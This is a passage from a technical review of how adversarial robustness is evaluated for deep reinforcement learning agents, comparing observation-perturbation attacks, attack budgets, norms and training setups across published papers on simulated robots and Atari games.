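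Three of the methods are the SA penalty, RADIAL and the worst-case critic from WocaR-RL, each used alone. Two more add the SA penalty, one to RADIAL and the other to the critic. The last three are RaC-SA, which tunes its penalty weight during training, and its variants RaC-Radial, which builds on RADIAL, and RaC-Mono, which aims to stop the worst-case return from falling between updates.

The next table shows how the number of attackers adds up. Each combination of settings ran with three random seeds.

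| Attack | What varied | Combinations | Attackers | CPU-hours |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| RS | Learning rate, weight of the smoothness term, speed of target updates | 144 | 432 | 172 |
| SA-RL | Two learning rates, bonus for randomness, initial randomness, limits on the output | 200 | 600 | 275 |
| PA-AD | Two learning rates, type of hidden unit, bonus for randomness, PPO's clipping range | 432 | 1,296 | 935 |
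| Total | | 776 | 2,328 | 1,382 |

Together, these attackers trained for about 4.2 billion steps against a victim that had trained for 2 million steps. The final return under each attack was measured over 1,000 episodes. Attacking the eight reported agents on all three robots took about 33,168 CPU-hours, not counting the time to train the agents or choose which to report.

Andam and colleagues contrast their 2,328 attackers with the 30, 50 or 216 of earlier work, but those smaller numbers seem to count one kind of attack at a time. Liang and colleagues, for example, trained 30 critics for RS and 100 attackers each for SA-RL and PA-AD, a total of 230 per agent. Andam and colleagues' search was about ten times as large as that.

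An increase of that size can matter a great deal. Of the 216 SA-RL settings that Sun and colleagues tried on Walker2d, only one brought the return below 2,000. A tester who drew settings at random from a similar pool would have a 13% chance of at least one such success with 30 attackers, 63% with 216, and 94% with 600.

### What the larger search found

The table gives the published results, rounded to whole numbers. "Critic" is the worst-case critic from WocaR-RL.

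| Robot | Method | Nominal | RS | SA-RL | PA-AD |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HalfCheetah | Critic | 5,666 | 401 | −89 | 51 |
| | Critic + SA | 4,786 | 4,397 | 4,469 | 4,458 |
| | RaC-Mono | 5,335 | 4,670 | 4,698 | 4,872 |
| | RADIAL | 4,054 | 4,028 | 4,037 | 4,033 |
| | RADIAL + SA | 5,272 | 4,614 | 4,620 | 4,780 |
| | RaC-Radial | 5,903 | 4,681 | 3,728 | 4,510 |
| | SA | 4,903 | 3,796 | 3,940 | 3,797 |
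| | RaC-SA | 4,983 | 4,802 | 4,818 | 4,831 |
| Hopper | Critic | 3,317 | 596 | 761 | 727 |
| | Critic + SA | 3,147 | 1,151 | 1,280 | 1,218 |
| | RaC-Mono | 2,782 | 1,157 | 1,217 | 1,367 |
| | RADIAL | 3,487 | 859 | 888 | 937 |
| | RADIAL + SA | 2,877 | 1,057 | 1,054 | 1,054 |
| | RaC-Radial | 2,617 | 1,526 | 1,487 | 1,525 |
| | SA | 3,555 | 1,363 | 1,129 | 1,141 |
| | RaC-SA | 2,276 | 1,227 | 1,074 | 1,112 |
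| Walker2d | Critic | 6,403 | 185 | 257 | 284 |
| | Critic + SA | 4,800 | 4,444 | 4,470 | 4,466 |
| | RaC-Mono | 4,434 | 2,667 | 3,108 | 1,603 |
| | RADIAL | 3,114 | 543 | 792 | 824 |
| | RADIAL + SA | 4,588 | 4,134 | 4,118 | 3,977 |
| | RaC-Radial | 5,585 | 4,849 | 4,845 | 4,644 |
| | SA | 6,129 | 803 | 401 | 591 |
| | RaC-SA | 5,763 | 4,858 | 3,866 | 4,339 |

Some agents with excellent nominal returns did very badly under attack. The agent trained with only the critic fell from 5,666 to −89 on HalfCheetah, and the one trained with only the SA penalty fell from 6,129 to 401 on Walker2d. Adding the SA penalty to either RADIAL or the critic raised the lowest return under attack on every robot, and a RaC agent did best by this measure on each.

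The most surprising result is that RS, the oldest and least computationally demanding of the three attacks, produced the lowest return for 13 of the 24 agents. SA-RL did so for eight and PA-AD for only three, although PA-AD used about two-thirds of the computing time. In the 2022 results of Liang and colleagues, PA-AD was the strongest attack on 21 of 24 agents and RS on none. The results may differ because RS gained the most from tuning, since it went from 30 critics to 432, or because the two teams' versions of PA-AD differ in strength.

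Many of RS's wins over SA-RL are tiny, but on Walker2d RS cut the RADIAL agent's reward to 543, while SA-RL cut it only to 792. Because these agents have no memory, this result means that SA-RL's 600 attackers did not include the best attack.

RaC-Mono on Walker2d shows even more clearly how attacks can miss the worst case. The 432 RS critics and 600 SA-RL attackers never reduced its return below 2,667, but PA-AD reduced it to 1,603. A tester who used only the first two attacks would have overestimated the worst-case return by more than 1,000.

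Close agreement between different attacks is better evidence that they have nearly reached the lowest possible return, particularly when the returns are well below nominal. On Hopper, the critic with the SA penalty has a nominal return of 3,147, and all three attacks reduced it to between 1,151 and 1,280. This agreement could still be misleading, because a Hopper that stands still for a full episode collects about 1,000. The attackers may all have learned to freeze the robot when toppling it early would have reduced its return further.

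### Rankings that depend on the attack

On each robot, the ranking of at least one pair of agents depends on the attack. In the next table, the first agent in each pair does better than the second under RS and worse under both other attacks.

| Robot | Pair | RS | SA-RL | PA-AD |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HalfCheetah | RaC-Radial / RADIAL + SA | 4,681 / 4,614 | 3,728 / 4,620 | 4,510 / 4,780 |
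| Hopper | SA / Critic + SA | 1,363 / 1,151 | 1,129 / 1,280 | 1,141 / 1,218 |
| Walker2d | RaC-SA / Critic + SA | 4,858 / 4,444 | 3,866 / 4,470 | 4,339 / 4,466 |

Random variation between test episodes doesn't explain the HalfCheetah reversal. With 1,000 episodes per agent, the gap under RS is 67, with a standard error of about 5. Under SA-RL, the gap is 893 in the other direction, with a standard error of about 40.

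RaC-Radial's returns on HalfCheetah also varied much more under SA-RL, with a standard deviation of 1,195 compared with 74 under RS. SA-RL apparently found a weakness that badly hurts the agent in some episodes and has little effect in others. None of the 432 RS critics revealed this weakness, so a paper that relied on RS would have reported a small win for RaC-Radial and missed a serious flaw.

### Comparison with earlier published scores

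Liang and colleagues tested SA, RADIAL and their own WocaR-RL on the same robots at the same budgets. The table compares the lowest return they published for each method with the lowest from 2026. For WocaR-RL, the 2026 columns use the critic with the SA penalty.

| Robot | Method | Nominal, 2022 | Lowest, 2022 | Nominal, 2026 | Lowest, 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HalfCheetah | SA | 3,632 | 2,512 | 4,903 | 3,796 |
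| | RADIAL | 4,724 | 2,674 | 4,054 | 4,028 |
| | WocaR-RL | 6,032 | 4,269 | 4,786 | 4,397 |
| Hopper | SA | 3,705 | 856 | 3,555 | 1,129 |
| | RADIAL | 3,740 | 1,439 | 3,487 | 859 |
| | WocaR-RL | 3,616 | 2,390 | 3,147 | 1,151 |
| Walker2d | SA | 4,487 | 1,042 | 6,129 | 401 |
| | RADIAL | 5,251 | 1,395 | 3,114 | 543 |
| | WocaR-RL | 4,156 | 2,722 | 4,800 | 4,444 |

The choice of row for WocaR-RL makes an enormous difference. The row that Andam and colleagues label "WocaR-RL" is the critic alone, which would put −89 beside the published 4,269 on HalfCheetah. But the original method also had an SA-style smoothing term, which it multiplied in each state by

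w(s) = max over a of Q(s, a) − min over a of Q(s, a),

so that the penalty is greatest where a wrong action would cost the most. (The PPO version replaces this with the value of the state minus the worst-case critic's lowest value for any action.) The "+ SA" row restores the term without these weights. The −89 is therefore not a retest of the published method.

The missing term may not explain the whole collapse. Liang and colleagues also trained agents without it and found that they still did better than ATLA agents on Hopper. The lowest returns they list there for the two kinds of ATLA agent are 1,232 and 1,529, while the 2026 critic alone reached only 596. The larger search may have found attacks that the 2022 tests missed, or the agents may differ in other ways. For instance, Liang and colleagues describe a WocaR-PPO network with a memory, which the 2026 agents lack.

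A larger search should lower the lowest return or leave it unchanged if the agents are the same and the attacks equally well built. The lowest return rose in five of the nine rows, so either the agents differ or some of the older attacks were stronger despite the smaller search. One likely reason is that Liang and colleagues trained 30 agents per method and reported one of middling performance, whereas the 2026 figures are for the best agent found.

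The SA penalty's results on Walker2d are easy to misread. Its return under attack fell from 2,076 in 2020 to 1,042 under PA-AD because of a better attack on what is almost certainly the same agent. The further fall to 401 in 2026 involves a new agent with a much higher nominal return, so it is unclear how much of that fall comes from the attack. Running the 2,328 attackers against the agents that earlier papers released would show how much.

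### Limits of the 2026 evaluation

Andam and colleagues picked agents with good nominal returns from the training runs and discarded those that did badly against 40 RS attackers. They then ran the full set of attacks on the rest and reported the agent that had the highest return under attack. An agent can rank first because it is robust or because the attackers happened to miss its weaknesses, so the reported score is probably too high. Training new attackers against the chosen agent would reduce this bias.

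Andam and colleagues report scores as interquartile means (IQM), which discard the lowest and highest quarters of the episodes and average the rest. This limits the effect of outliers, but an attack that ruins a fifth of all episodes may barely change the IQM. Under RS, RaC-Radial has an IQM of 4,849 on Walker2d with a standard deviation of 2,002. An agent that scored 4,850 in 78% of episodes and zero in the rest would produce nearly the same figures, but its mean return would be only 3,783.

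The distortion can also go the other way, with the interquartile mean (IQM) falling below the mean. On Walker2d, the SA agent has an IQM of 401 and a standard deviation of 2,097. If it earned 400 in four episodes out of five and 5,600 in the fifth, the standard deviation would be about that large and the mean would be 1,440. The worst-case return is defined as an expected return, which the mean estimates, unlike the IQM.

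This could change the ranking on Walker2d. RaC-Radial's lowest IQM is 4,644, compared with 4,444 for the critic with the SA penalty. But the second agent's returns vary much less under every attack, so its mean may well be higher.

The evaluation also leaves out several hard cases: Ant (where PA-AD was most successful), all Atari games, agents with a memory, and agents trained by the ATLA method. It also doesn't show how the lowest return changed as the number of attackers grew. If the last thousand attackers lowered it only slightly, other researchers could save most of the computing time, but if it was still falling, even 2,328 attackers were too few.

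Finally, all three attacks are older than the RaC methods they test, and nobody has yet reported an attack designed specifically for RaC. Each attacker adapts to its victim by training against it or its critic, which makes the test harder than a fixed attack on a classifier. But the attackers' objectives stay the same for every defence, and defended image classifiers often failed only after someone had changed the attack's objective to suit the defence.

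## Whether equal attack budgets mean equal threats

Two teams can search equally hard for attacks and report the same perturbation limit ε, and still test their agents against different threats. The tests may differ in the norm used to measure the size of a change, the unit of ε, the number of steps the attacker may alter, what the attacker knows, or how much the attacker may practise against the agent.

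### One number, two norms

Most papers use one of two norms. The L∞ norm is the largest change to any single entry, and the L2 norm is the Euclidean length, √(δ₁² + … + δₙ²). If an attacker changes each of eight readings by 0.05, the L∞ norm is 0.05, but the L2 norm is 0.05 × √8 ≈ 0.14. The gap widens as the number of entries grows. An Atari agent with four stacked frames receives 28,224 pixel values, and changing each by 1/255 gives an L2 norm of 168/255 ≈ 0.66.

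An attacker with a Euclidean limit of 0.05 who spreads the change evenly over eight readings can move each one by only 0.018. At its largest budget, RoAd-RL set this tighter limit for SAC but not for DQN.

No fixed factor corrects for this, because the effect of the norm depends on the victim. If an agent computes a linear score with weights w, an attacker can shift the score by at most

ε · (|w₁| + … + |wₙ|) under an L∞ limit, and ε · √(w₁² + … + wₙ²) under an L2 limit.

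For a linear function with weights (2, −1, 0.5) and ε = 0.1, an L∞ attacker can shift the output by up to 0.35 and an L2 attacker by up to 0.23. If only one weight is nonzero, both can shift it equally far. If all n weights have the same size, the L∞ attacker can shift it √n times as far as the L2 attacker, which is 168 times for the Atari agent.

### What one unit of ε stands for

Attack budgets for images are easy to convert between pixel scales, since a change of 1/255 on a scale from 0 to 1 is a change of 1 on a scale from 0 to 255.

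Attack budgets for robot tasks are harder to compare because most papers express them in standard deviations. For a reading with standard deviation σ, a budget of ε allows a physical error of up to ε·σ, so the threat also depends on the standard deviations used to rescale the readings. In *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*, the budgets for DDPG agents range from 0.05 on Walker2d to 1.5 on Reacher, an arm-reaching task where the attacker can shift every reading by up to 1.5 standard deviations.

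Two agents on the same robot can also have different normalisers. Suppose a joint's speed has a standard deviation of 2 radians per second under an agent that moves it vigorously, and 0.5 under a more cautious agent. At ε = 0.15, the attacker can falsify the vigorous agent's reading by 0.3 radians per second and the cautious agent's by 0.075. The cautious agent may then look more robust just because its attacker was limited to smaller physical changes in the reading.

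This could affect the results in *Robust off-policy Reinforcement Learning via Soft Constrained Adversary* (Nakanishi, Kubo and colleagues, 2024). Each SAC agent keeps running statistics of the readings it receives during training, and the learned attackers, SA-RL and PA-AD, use the victim's statistics to scale their attacks. On HalfCheetah, ordinary SAC had a median nominal return of 13,111, while SAC with the SA penalty had 7,769. The task mainly rewards speed, so the ordinary agents must run much faster, and their speed readings probably vary more. Some of their fall to −1,140 under SA-RL may therefore come from a physically larger attack. Nakanishi and colleagues argue that treating every agent the same way keeps the evaluation uniform, but the attack budgets are equal only when measured in each agent's standard deviations.

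A shared normaliser avoids the problem. For their DDPG agents, Zhang and colleagues took the standard deviations from an ordinary agent running without attacks. Even then, the budget reflects how much a reading varies, not how easily someone could falsify it. A reading that barely changes gets a tiny physical budget, even if its sensor is bad.

### A frame that the agent sees four times

When each observation an Atari agent receives consists of the last four frames, each frame appears in four successive observations. An attacker who may alter the whole observation can add a faint ball to a frame at one step and remove it from the same frame at the next.

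An attacker who tampers with the camera has less freedom. They can alter each frame only once, as it arrives, which means choosing 7,056 new pixel values per step instead of 28,224. The agent then uses the altered frame in four decisions, so a change that helps the attack now may hinder it three steps later. To plan well, this attacker must also keep track of the altered frames still in the agent's memory, so an attack rule that depends only on the true current state may no longer be the strongest.

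A paper could describe either rewriting the whole frame stack or tampering with the camera as "1/255 per pixel". Rewriting the stack permits every attack that camera tampering does, so the agent's worst-case return under camera tampering is at least as high as under stack rewriting. But a score under one threat isn't enough to calculate the gap between them. For agents that see a single frame, such as those in the 2020 protocol, the two threats are the same.

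### When the attacker may strike

The usual tests let the attacker alter every observation. In 2017, Lin and colleagues instead limited the attacker to a subset of steps and asked which ones to choose. As Pan, Xiao and colleagues (2022), in *Characterizing Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning*, describe the method, it selects the frames in which the policy most strongly prefers its best action to its worst. One way to write this preference is

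c(s) = max over a of π(a|s) − min over a of π(a|s),

with an attack whenever c(s) exceeds a threshold. If an agent gives three actions the probabilities 0.90, 0.07 and 0.03, the gap is 0.87, and the attacker strikes. With 0.36, 0.33 and 0.31, the gap is 0.05, and the attacker waits, because a wrong action probably matters little there. A policy can also be confident when nothing is at stake, so the rule won't always find the most harmful moments.

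Behzadan and Hsu (2019), in *RL-Based Method for Benchmarking the Adversarial Resilience and Robustness*, let the attacker learn when to strike, and measure attacks by their number instead of their size. Their measures use adversarial regret, which is the nominal return minus the attacked return:

- Resilience is the smallest number of attacked steps that causes the greatest possible regret.
- Robustness is the greatest regret that an attacker can cause with at most a given number of attacked steps, so a lower figure is better.

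To estimate both, they assume that every attack forces the victim to take the action with the lowest estimated value. A DQN attacker then learns when to attack. It receives a penalty of 1 for each attack and, at the end of the episode, a reward equal to the highest possible return minus the victim's return. For the robustness measure, the attacker can exceed the attack limit, but each attack beyond it carries a larger penalty.

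Three agents were tested on CartPole, where an agent earns a reward of 1 for every step it keeps a pole upright, up to 500. A2C is related to A3C.

| Agent | Attacked steps per episode | Regret | Regret with about five attacked steps |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DQN | 6.95 | 491 | 463 |
| PPO | 7.72 | 490 | 268 |
| A2C | 8.71 | 488 | 224 |

Without a tight limit on the number of attacks, all three agents fail almost completely, and the small differences in the number of attacked steps would be weak grounds for ranking them. A limit of five attacks separates the agents much more clearly, and DQN loses about twice as much as A2C. This is a good reason to report regret at several limits, although the results cover only one simple task.

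The attacks came mostly at the start of the episodes. Behzadan and Hsu say this contradicts an assumption they attribute to Lin and colleagues, that attacks work best near the end. But this result was almost inevitable in CartPole. If the unattacked agents earn close to 500, a regret of 491 means the pole fell after about nine steps, roughly seven of which were attacked. Such a short episode has no late steps to attack. An early fall also always loses the most reward in CartPole, whereas in Pong the best moment to attack may be just before the ball reaches the paddle.

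Counting attacked steps usefully separates the harm that wrong actions do from how easily small input changes cause them. But it ignores that ease completely, so an agent whose actions no small change can alter could get the same resilience score as one that any faint noise misleads. The count may also be too high, because the learned attacker can miss a shorter sequence of attacks, or too low for a real attacker whose attempts sometimes fail.

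Like Korkmaz's impact score, regret also penalises an agent for having more to lose, even if it still earns more under attack.

### What the attacker knows and how often it may ask

A black-box attacker who trains a substitute agent needs no contact with the victim, but does need access to the same environment.

Pan and colleagues study black-box attackers who instead send inputs to the victim and read its outputs. This would be the position of a customer who receives a program containing the agent, or who uses it through an online service. The attacker can estimate the gradient by finite differences, raising and lowering one entry at a time by a small amount h:

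gradient for entry i ≈ [L(s + h·eᵢ) − L(s − h·eᵢ)] / 2h,

where L is the attacker's loss and eᵢ is 1 at entry i and 0 elsewhere. With n entries, each gradient takes 2n queries. That is 22 for Hopper but 56,448 for an Atari agent with four frames, and ten-step PGD would need more than half a million for every observation it alters.

They reduce this computation in two ways. Large gradients tend to cluster in an image, so their improved method tests some random pixels and then searches only around those with large gradients. They also compute perturbations on a few important frames and reuse them on similar frames nearby in time, so the attacker may still alter many frames. "Attacks on 10% of frames" can therefore mean two different threats, depending on whether the attacker computes perturbations for 10% of the frames or alters 10% of them.

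A query limit can be a real security measure, because an online service can cap queries or charge for them. An attacker with a copy of the program has no such limit. Learned attackers also need many episodes of practice against the victim. Andam and colleagues trained 2,328 attackers per agent, but a paper that used only one could report the same ε.

### Limiting attacks by the reward they leave attainable

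A fixed ε can also be too strict in one state and too lenient in another. *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning*, from January 2026, gives the example of a narrow bridge. An agent in open country can recover from very large errors in its observations, but the same errors on the bridge may make crossing practically impossible for any agent, however long it trains.

The paper therefore limits the attack by the reward that remains attainable. An attack is α-reward-preserving for an action in a given state if

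Q_attacked ≥ Q_worst + α · (Q_nominal − Q_worst).

Each Q is the return the best policy for that condition could earn after the action. Suppose the best policy earns 100 without an attack, and a policy adapted to the strongest permitted attack earns 20. With α = 0.6, the attacker must leave a return of at least 20 + 0.6 × 80 = 68 attainable. With α = 1, the attack cannot lower the attainable return at all, and with α = 0, only the original budget limits the attack.

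α also determines how cautious an agent should be. If we ignore a correction term, a safer action is better when its gain in the worst case is more than α/(1 − α) times its loss without an attack. At α = 0.6 the factor is 1.5, so a detour that loses 10 without an attack is worthwhile only if it gains more than 15 under the worst attack. In a small grid world with attacks on the dynamics, an agent trained for the full worst case became too cautious to reach the goal, but with α = 0.3 the agent reached it.

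Nobody can compute these best policies for a deep network, so the practical method uses a slowly updated copy of the agent in their place. At each step:

1. A gradient attack chooses the direction in which to alter the observation.
2. A learned critic predicts the return for 40 attack strengths, and the program selects the largest strength that meets the condition.
3. The program draws the actual strength at random, with a 99% chance that it is no greater than the selected one.

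Attack strength is drawn from an exponential distribution whose average here is only about 22% of the selected strength, so the attacks are much milder than the condition allows.

The experiments used a HalfCheetah agent trained with SAC for 20 million steps and then for 30 million more under attack. Agents trained with α between 0.3 and 0.7 performed well over a wide range of attack strengths, and α = 0.6 did best. Agents trained at one fixed strength did well mainly at that strength. Agents trained at random strengths were robust over a wider range, but earned lower returns than the α = 0.6 agents with or without an attack. Under other kinds of attack, some of the simpler methods did slightly better at particular strengths. These results are promising, but the evidence is thin because it comes from one robot, with three training seeds per setting.

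α would be a poor way to score agents if the tester used the victim itself to judge how much reward remains attainable. A fragile agent would get a weak attack and a robust agent a strong one, so both would keep roughly the same share of their return, and the score would mostly reflect the chosen α. The paper avoids this by testing its finished agents at fixed attack strengths. A benchmark could use α only if it calibrated every victim's attacks on the same reference agent.

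### Replacing the hard limit with a likely error

A hard limit treats an error just inside it as fully permitted and one just outside it as impossible. Real sensor noise often has no such edge. Nakanishi and colleagues therefore start from a distribution p of errors that the tester expects, such as Gaussian noise, and let the attacker depart from it at a price. Their soft-constrained adversary ν minimises

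E[Q(s, a)] + τ · D(ν ‖ p),

where a is the action the agent takes after seeing the false observation, D measures how far the attacker's distribution is from p, and τ sets the price. If D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the best attacker shows the false observation ŝ with probability proportional to

p(ŝ) · exp(−Q(s, π(ŝ))/τ).

In practice, the attacker draws 64 false observations from p and picks one, favouring those that lead to low-valued actions. If two candidates lead to actions worth 100 and 96, the attacker is 2.7 times as likely to pick the one worth 96 when τ = 4, but almost equally likely to pick either when τ = 2,048. As τ approaches zero, the attacker becomes certain to pick the candidate that leads to the lowest-valued action.

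The table gives the paper's HalfCheetah results under Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.15. Each figure is a median over 16 trained agents. SofA-SAC, the paper's method, trains against this attacker at τ = 4.

| Agent | Nominal | Plain noise | τ = 24 | τ = 4 | τ = 1 | Worst of 64 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary SAC | 13,111 | 3,076 | 1,747 | 423 | 38 | −8 |
| SAC with SA penalty | 7,769 | 6,811 | 6,369 | 3,321 | 2,096 | 1,804 |
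| SofA-SAC | 7,721 | 7,269 | 7,212 | 6,026 | 3,444 | 2,660 |

SofA-SAC leads at every attack setting here, but this does not hold for every robot. On Hopper, it beats the SA penalty 3,160 to 2,626 at τ = 4 but loses 568 to 1,416 when the attacker picks the worst of 64, a reversal that tests at a single value of τ would not have shown.

Soft limits suit a tester who knows how a sensor usually errs, but they add settings that papers must match. The penalty weight τ is in the same units as the return, so τ = 4 is a different threat on a robot with larger rewards. The number of samples also matters, because the worst of 6,400 would usually do more harm than the worst of 64. The attack also relies on the victim's critic. Nakanishi and colleagues note that their robust training makes the critic account for attacks, which gives the attacker better guidance against their agents. That would make their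 reported lead an underestimate.

EpsA-SAC agents train against a mixture of random errors and gradient attacks inside the usual L∞ limit. Under the SA-RL attack, they scored 5,501 on HalfCheetah, compared with 1,065 for agents trained with the SA penalty. On Walker2d, the agents trained with the SA penalty scored higher, 5,741 to 5,225.

### Three meanings of 0.15

The threats in these two papers are very different, though the results look comparable. Both papers attack SAC agents on HalfCheetah, report results at an attack budget of 0.15, and use a gradient attack that searches for a false observation leading to an action the critic rates as bad.

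On HalfCheetah, where each observation has 17 readings, an attack budget of 0.15 allows much larger changes under an L∞ limit than under a Euclidean one. In the L∞ tests by Nakanishi and colleagues, the attacker may change each reading by up to 0.15, so the whole change can have a Euclidean length of up to 0.15 × √17 = 0.62. *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* limits that length to 0.15, which allows only 0.036 per reading if the change is spread evenly. The changes it permits fill about a millionth of the volume that the L∞ limit allows. The units may also differ, because the paper's list of settings includes no normaliser for the observations.

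The same number has a third meaning in the Gaussian tests, where Nakanishi and colleagues use "ε = 0.15" for the standard deviation of the noise. The noise on each reading exceeds 0.15 in magnitude about a third of the time, and the chance that it stays within 0.15 on all 17 readings is about 1 in 660. The next table compares their L∞ and Gaussian results on HalfCheetah.

| Test at "0.15" | Ordinary SAC | SAC with SA penalty |
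| --- | --- | --- |
| Uniform noise within ±0.15 | 4,548 | 7,404 |
| Gaussian noise | 3,076 | 6,811 |
| Gradient attack on the critic within ±0.15 | 770 | 2,158 |
| Worst of 64 Gaussian samples | −8 | 1,804 |

Gaussian noise did more harm than uniform noise, whose standard deviation was only 0.087. Surprisingly, picking the worst of 64 random samples did more harm than a ten-step gradient attack, probably because the samples could exceed the limit set for the gradient attack.

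### Which budgets can be converted

A reader can exactly convert a pixel budget from one scale to another, or a normalised budget into physical units if the paper publishes the standard deviation of every reading. Researchers could add these numbers with almost no effort.

An attack budget in one norm has no exact equivalent in another, only upper and lower bounds. When both use the same units, any change with a Euclidean (L2) length of at most 0.15 also satisfies an L∞ limit of 0.15, and in HalfCheetah any change of at most 0.036 per reading has an L2 length of at most 0.15. HalfCheetah's worst-case return at an L2 budget of 0.15 must therefore lie between its worst-case returns at L∞ budgets of 0.036 and 0.15. Those two returns can be far apart, because an agent may be safe at the smaller budget and fail completely at the larger one.

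If a published score shows that an agent is vulnerable to one set of attacks, the agent is also vulnerable to any larger set that contains it. For example, an agent defeated by an attack with a Euclidean limit of 0.15 is also vulnerable at an L∞ limit of 0.15, because the same attack is permitted there. If the agent survives, that doesn't show whether it would survive the larger set. The same reasoning applies when one attacker may alter every frame and another only some of them, or when one attacker knows everything the other does and more. A certificate of robustness against the larger set of attacks also covers the smaller set.

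No formula converts a number of attacked steps into a size of change, a Gaussian standard deviation into a hard limit, or a share of attainable reward into either. How these budgets correspond depends on the agent and environment, so the only way to compare such results is to run both attacks on the same trained agents.

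## Whether differences come from the method, the training setup or chance

Even if two papers test the same threat with equally strong attacks, one agent may score higher for reasons other than its training method. It may have trained for twice as long, used a network with memory, or come from a lucky run.

### How the main papers trained their agents

The table compares the setups for PPO agents on the simulated robots. The SA column covers *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*, the ATLA column covers *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary*, and the RADIAL column covers the paper by Oikarinen and colleagues. The last column covers the eight methods that Andam and colleagues compared. A dash means the paper's main text doesn't give the detail.

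| | SA, 2020 | ATLA, 2021 | RADIAL, 2021 | WocaR-RL, 2022 | Eight methods, 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Network | Two layers of 64 units | With or without memory | Code from 2020 | Memory layer of 64 units | Two layers of 64 units |
| Training steps | 2 million (Humanoid 10 million) | 5 million (Ant 10 million) | 4.1 million | 2 million (Ant 7.5 million) | 2 million |
| Training budget | Same as test | Same as test | 0.075 (HalfCheetah 0.15), tested from 0.0375 to 0.15 | Same as test | Same as test |
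| Budget schedule | Rises over first 75% of training | – | – | Rises gradually | Rises over first 75%; no schedule for RaC |
| Environments | OpenAI Gym | OpenAI Gym | Code from 2020 | Code from earlier papers | Gymnasium |
| Settings searched | Penalty weight (six values) | – | – | Grid search | Learning rates, penalty weights and others |
| Agents trained | At least 15 | 21 | – | 30 | Three per setting |
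| Agent reported | One, with box plots for the rest | Median | – | Middling | Best |

No two columns match. The first and last are closest, but they differ in the environment library, the search and the choice of agent. Gymnasium succeeded OpenAI Gym. If an update to the library changes a robot's friction or reward rule, every agent's return changes, so Hopper scores from 2020 and 2026 may come from slightly different tasks.

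The setups for other algorithms also differ. Zhang and colleagues report the median of 11 agents for DDPG. They trained their Atari agents for only 6 million frames, compared with 20 million in most DQN papers, because training one agent took 15 to 50 hours. Their nominal Atari scores may therefore be lower than those in papers that don't study robustness.

Which agent a paper reports can change a method's score by more than many published improvements do. Suppose a method produces agents whose returns under attack average 3,000, with a standard deviation of 800 between training runs. The median of 21 agents will be close to 3,000, but the best of 21 will typically be about 4,500. The best agent is useful to anyone who wants to download and run it, but its score is a poor estimate of what the next training run will produce.

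### Memory, training time and tuning

The ATLA experiments show how much of a score can come from the network. The next table gives the median agent's lowest return under six types of attack.

| Robot | PPO | PPO with memory | ATLA | ATLA with memory | ATLA with memory and SA penalty |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hopper | 636 | 784 | 976 | 1,224 | 1,772 |
| Walker2d | 1,086 | 1,259 | 2,213 | 3,219 | 3,239 |
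| HalfCheetah | −660 | −886 | 2,170 | 2,485 | 4,806 |
| Ant | −872 | −513 | 33 | 716 | 3,765 |

Adding memory barely helps ordinary PPO and lowers its score on HalfCheetah, but it raises the ATLA agents' scores by 248 to 1,006. Adding the SA penalty as well raises their score by about 3,000 on Ant but by almost nothing on Walker2d.

Some of these gains could be due to chance. If scores vary across training runs with a standard deviation of 800, the difference between the medians of two sets of 21 runs has a standard error of about 310. The gain of 1,006 on Walker2d would then be convincing, but the gain of 248 on Hopper would not.

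The WocaR-RL paper compares its agents, which have a memory, with SA-PPO agents that don't. On every robot, the WocaR-RL agent's lowest return under attack is at least 1,500 higher than the SA-PPO agent's. Adding memory raised this return by less than 1,500 for every ATLA agent, so memory may explain part of the lead but probably not all of it.

Training time also affects the results. The WocaR-RL paper reports scores for competing methods retrained for fewer steps. Reducing RADIAL's training to 2 million steps cut its nominal return on Walker2d from 5,251 to 2,143, and its return under the SA-RL attack from 3,320 to 1,078. On Ant, where training fell from 10 million steps to 7.5 million, RADIAL's return under the PA-AD attack dropped from 1,544 to 157. But the ATLA agent on Walker2d did better under PA-AD after the shorter training, scoring 1,544 compared with 1,224 after the longer training.

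Giving every method the same number of steps, as Andam and colleagues did, therefore shows which method does best with 2 million steps but puts slow learners at a disadvantage. RADIAL's nominal return on Walker2d was only 3,114 in their tests, probably in part because the agent had half the training that Oikarinen and colleagues gave theirs. A paper could report results both at equal steps and after each method stops improving.

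Tuning a baseline can improve its results as much as a new method does. With published learning rates, ordinary PPO earned only about 2,000 on Humanoid after 10 million steps. Zhang and colleagues raised this to about 5,000 by searching for better rates. SA-PPO did well with either set of rates and earned at least 6,400 in the main results. Without the extra search, the paper could have reported that SA-PPO tripled the nominal return, when its return was only about a quarter higher than the well-tuned baseline's.

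Zhang and colleagues' PPO comparison mostly favours the baseline, because they tuned the shared settings for ordinary PPO and searched only over the penalty weight for SA-PPO. On RoadRunner, however, their DQN comparison favours SA-DQN. To help it converge, they updated its target network (a slowly changing copy that stabilises learning) every 32,000 steps, compared with every 2,000 for ordinary DQN. This change may explain part of the difference in RoadRunner scores.

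A method can also score higher because more settings were tried for it. If Andam and colleagues ran every combination they list, they tried 72 settings for the SA penalty and 432 for RaC-SA, including the three tolerances. At three seeds per setting, that is 216 training runs for SA and about 1,300 for RaC-SA, which gave RaC-SA more chances to produce an outstanding agent. If all the settings were equally good and runs differed by a standard deviation of 800, the larger search would gain about 430 points by luck. That is much less than RaC-SA's lead of 3,465 on Walker2d, but a large part of its lead of 1,006 on HalfCheetah.

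### Recent tests that hold the attack fixed

A few studies from 2026 change one part of training and keep the test the same. Andam and colleagues varied the drop in return that RaC-Radial tolerates during training, then attacked the agents with RS. On HalfCheetah, the agent scored 888 with a tolerance of 10%, 4,680 with 20% and 3,769 with 50%. Changing this one setting made a bigger difference than switching between most of the methods in their main comparison. The strictest tolerance gave the worst result, so requiring more robustness during training doesn't necessarily produce it.

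*Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* searched over α and two settings for the size of the training attacks, repeating the search for three types of training attack. It tested the agents at fixed attack strengths of up to 0.2. The combination of α = 0.6 with size settings of 0.3 and 0.5 worked well for all three types. This is better evidence than a good result with only one type, but the reported results come from the same tests used to choose the settings.

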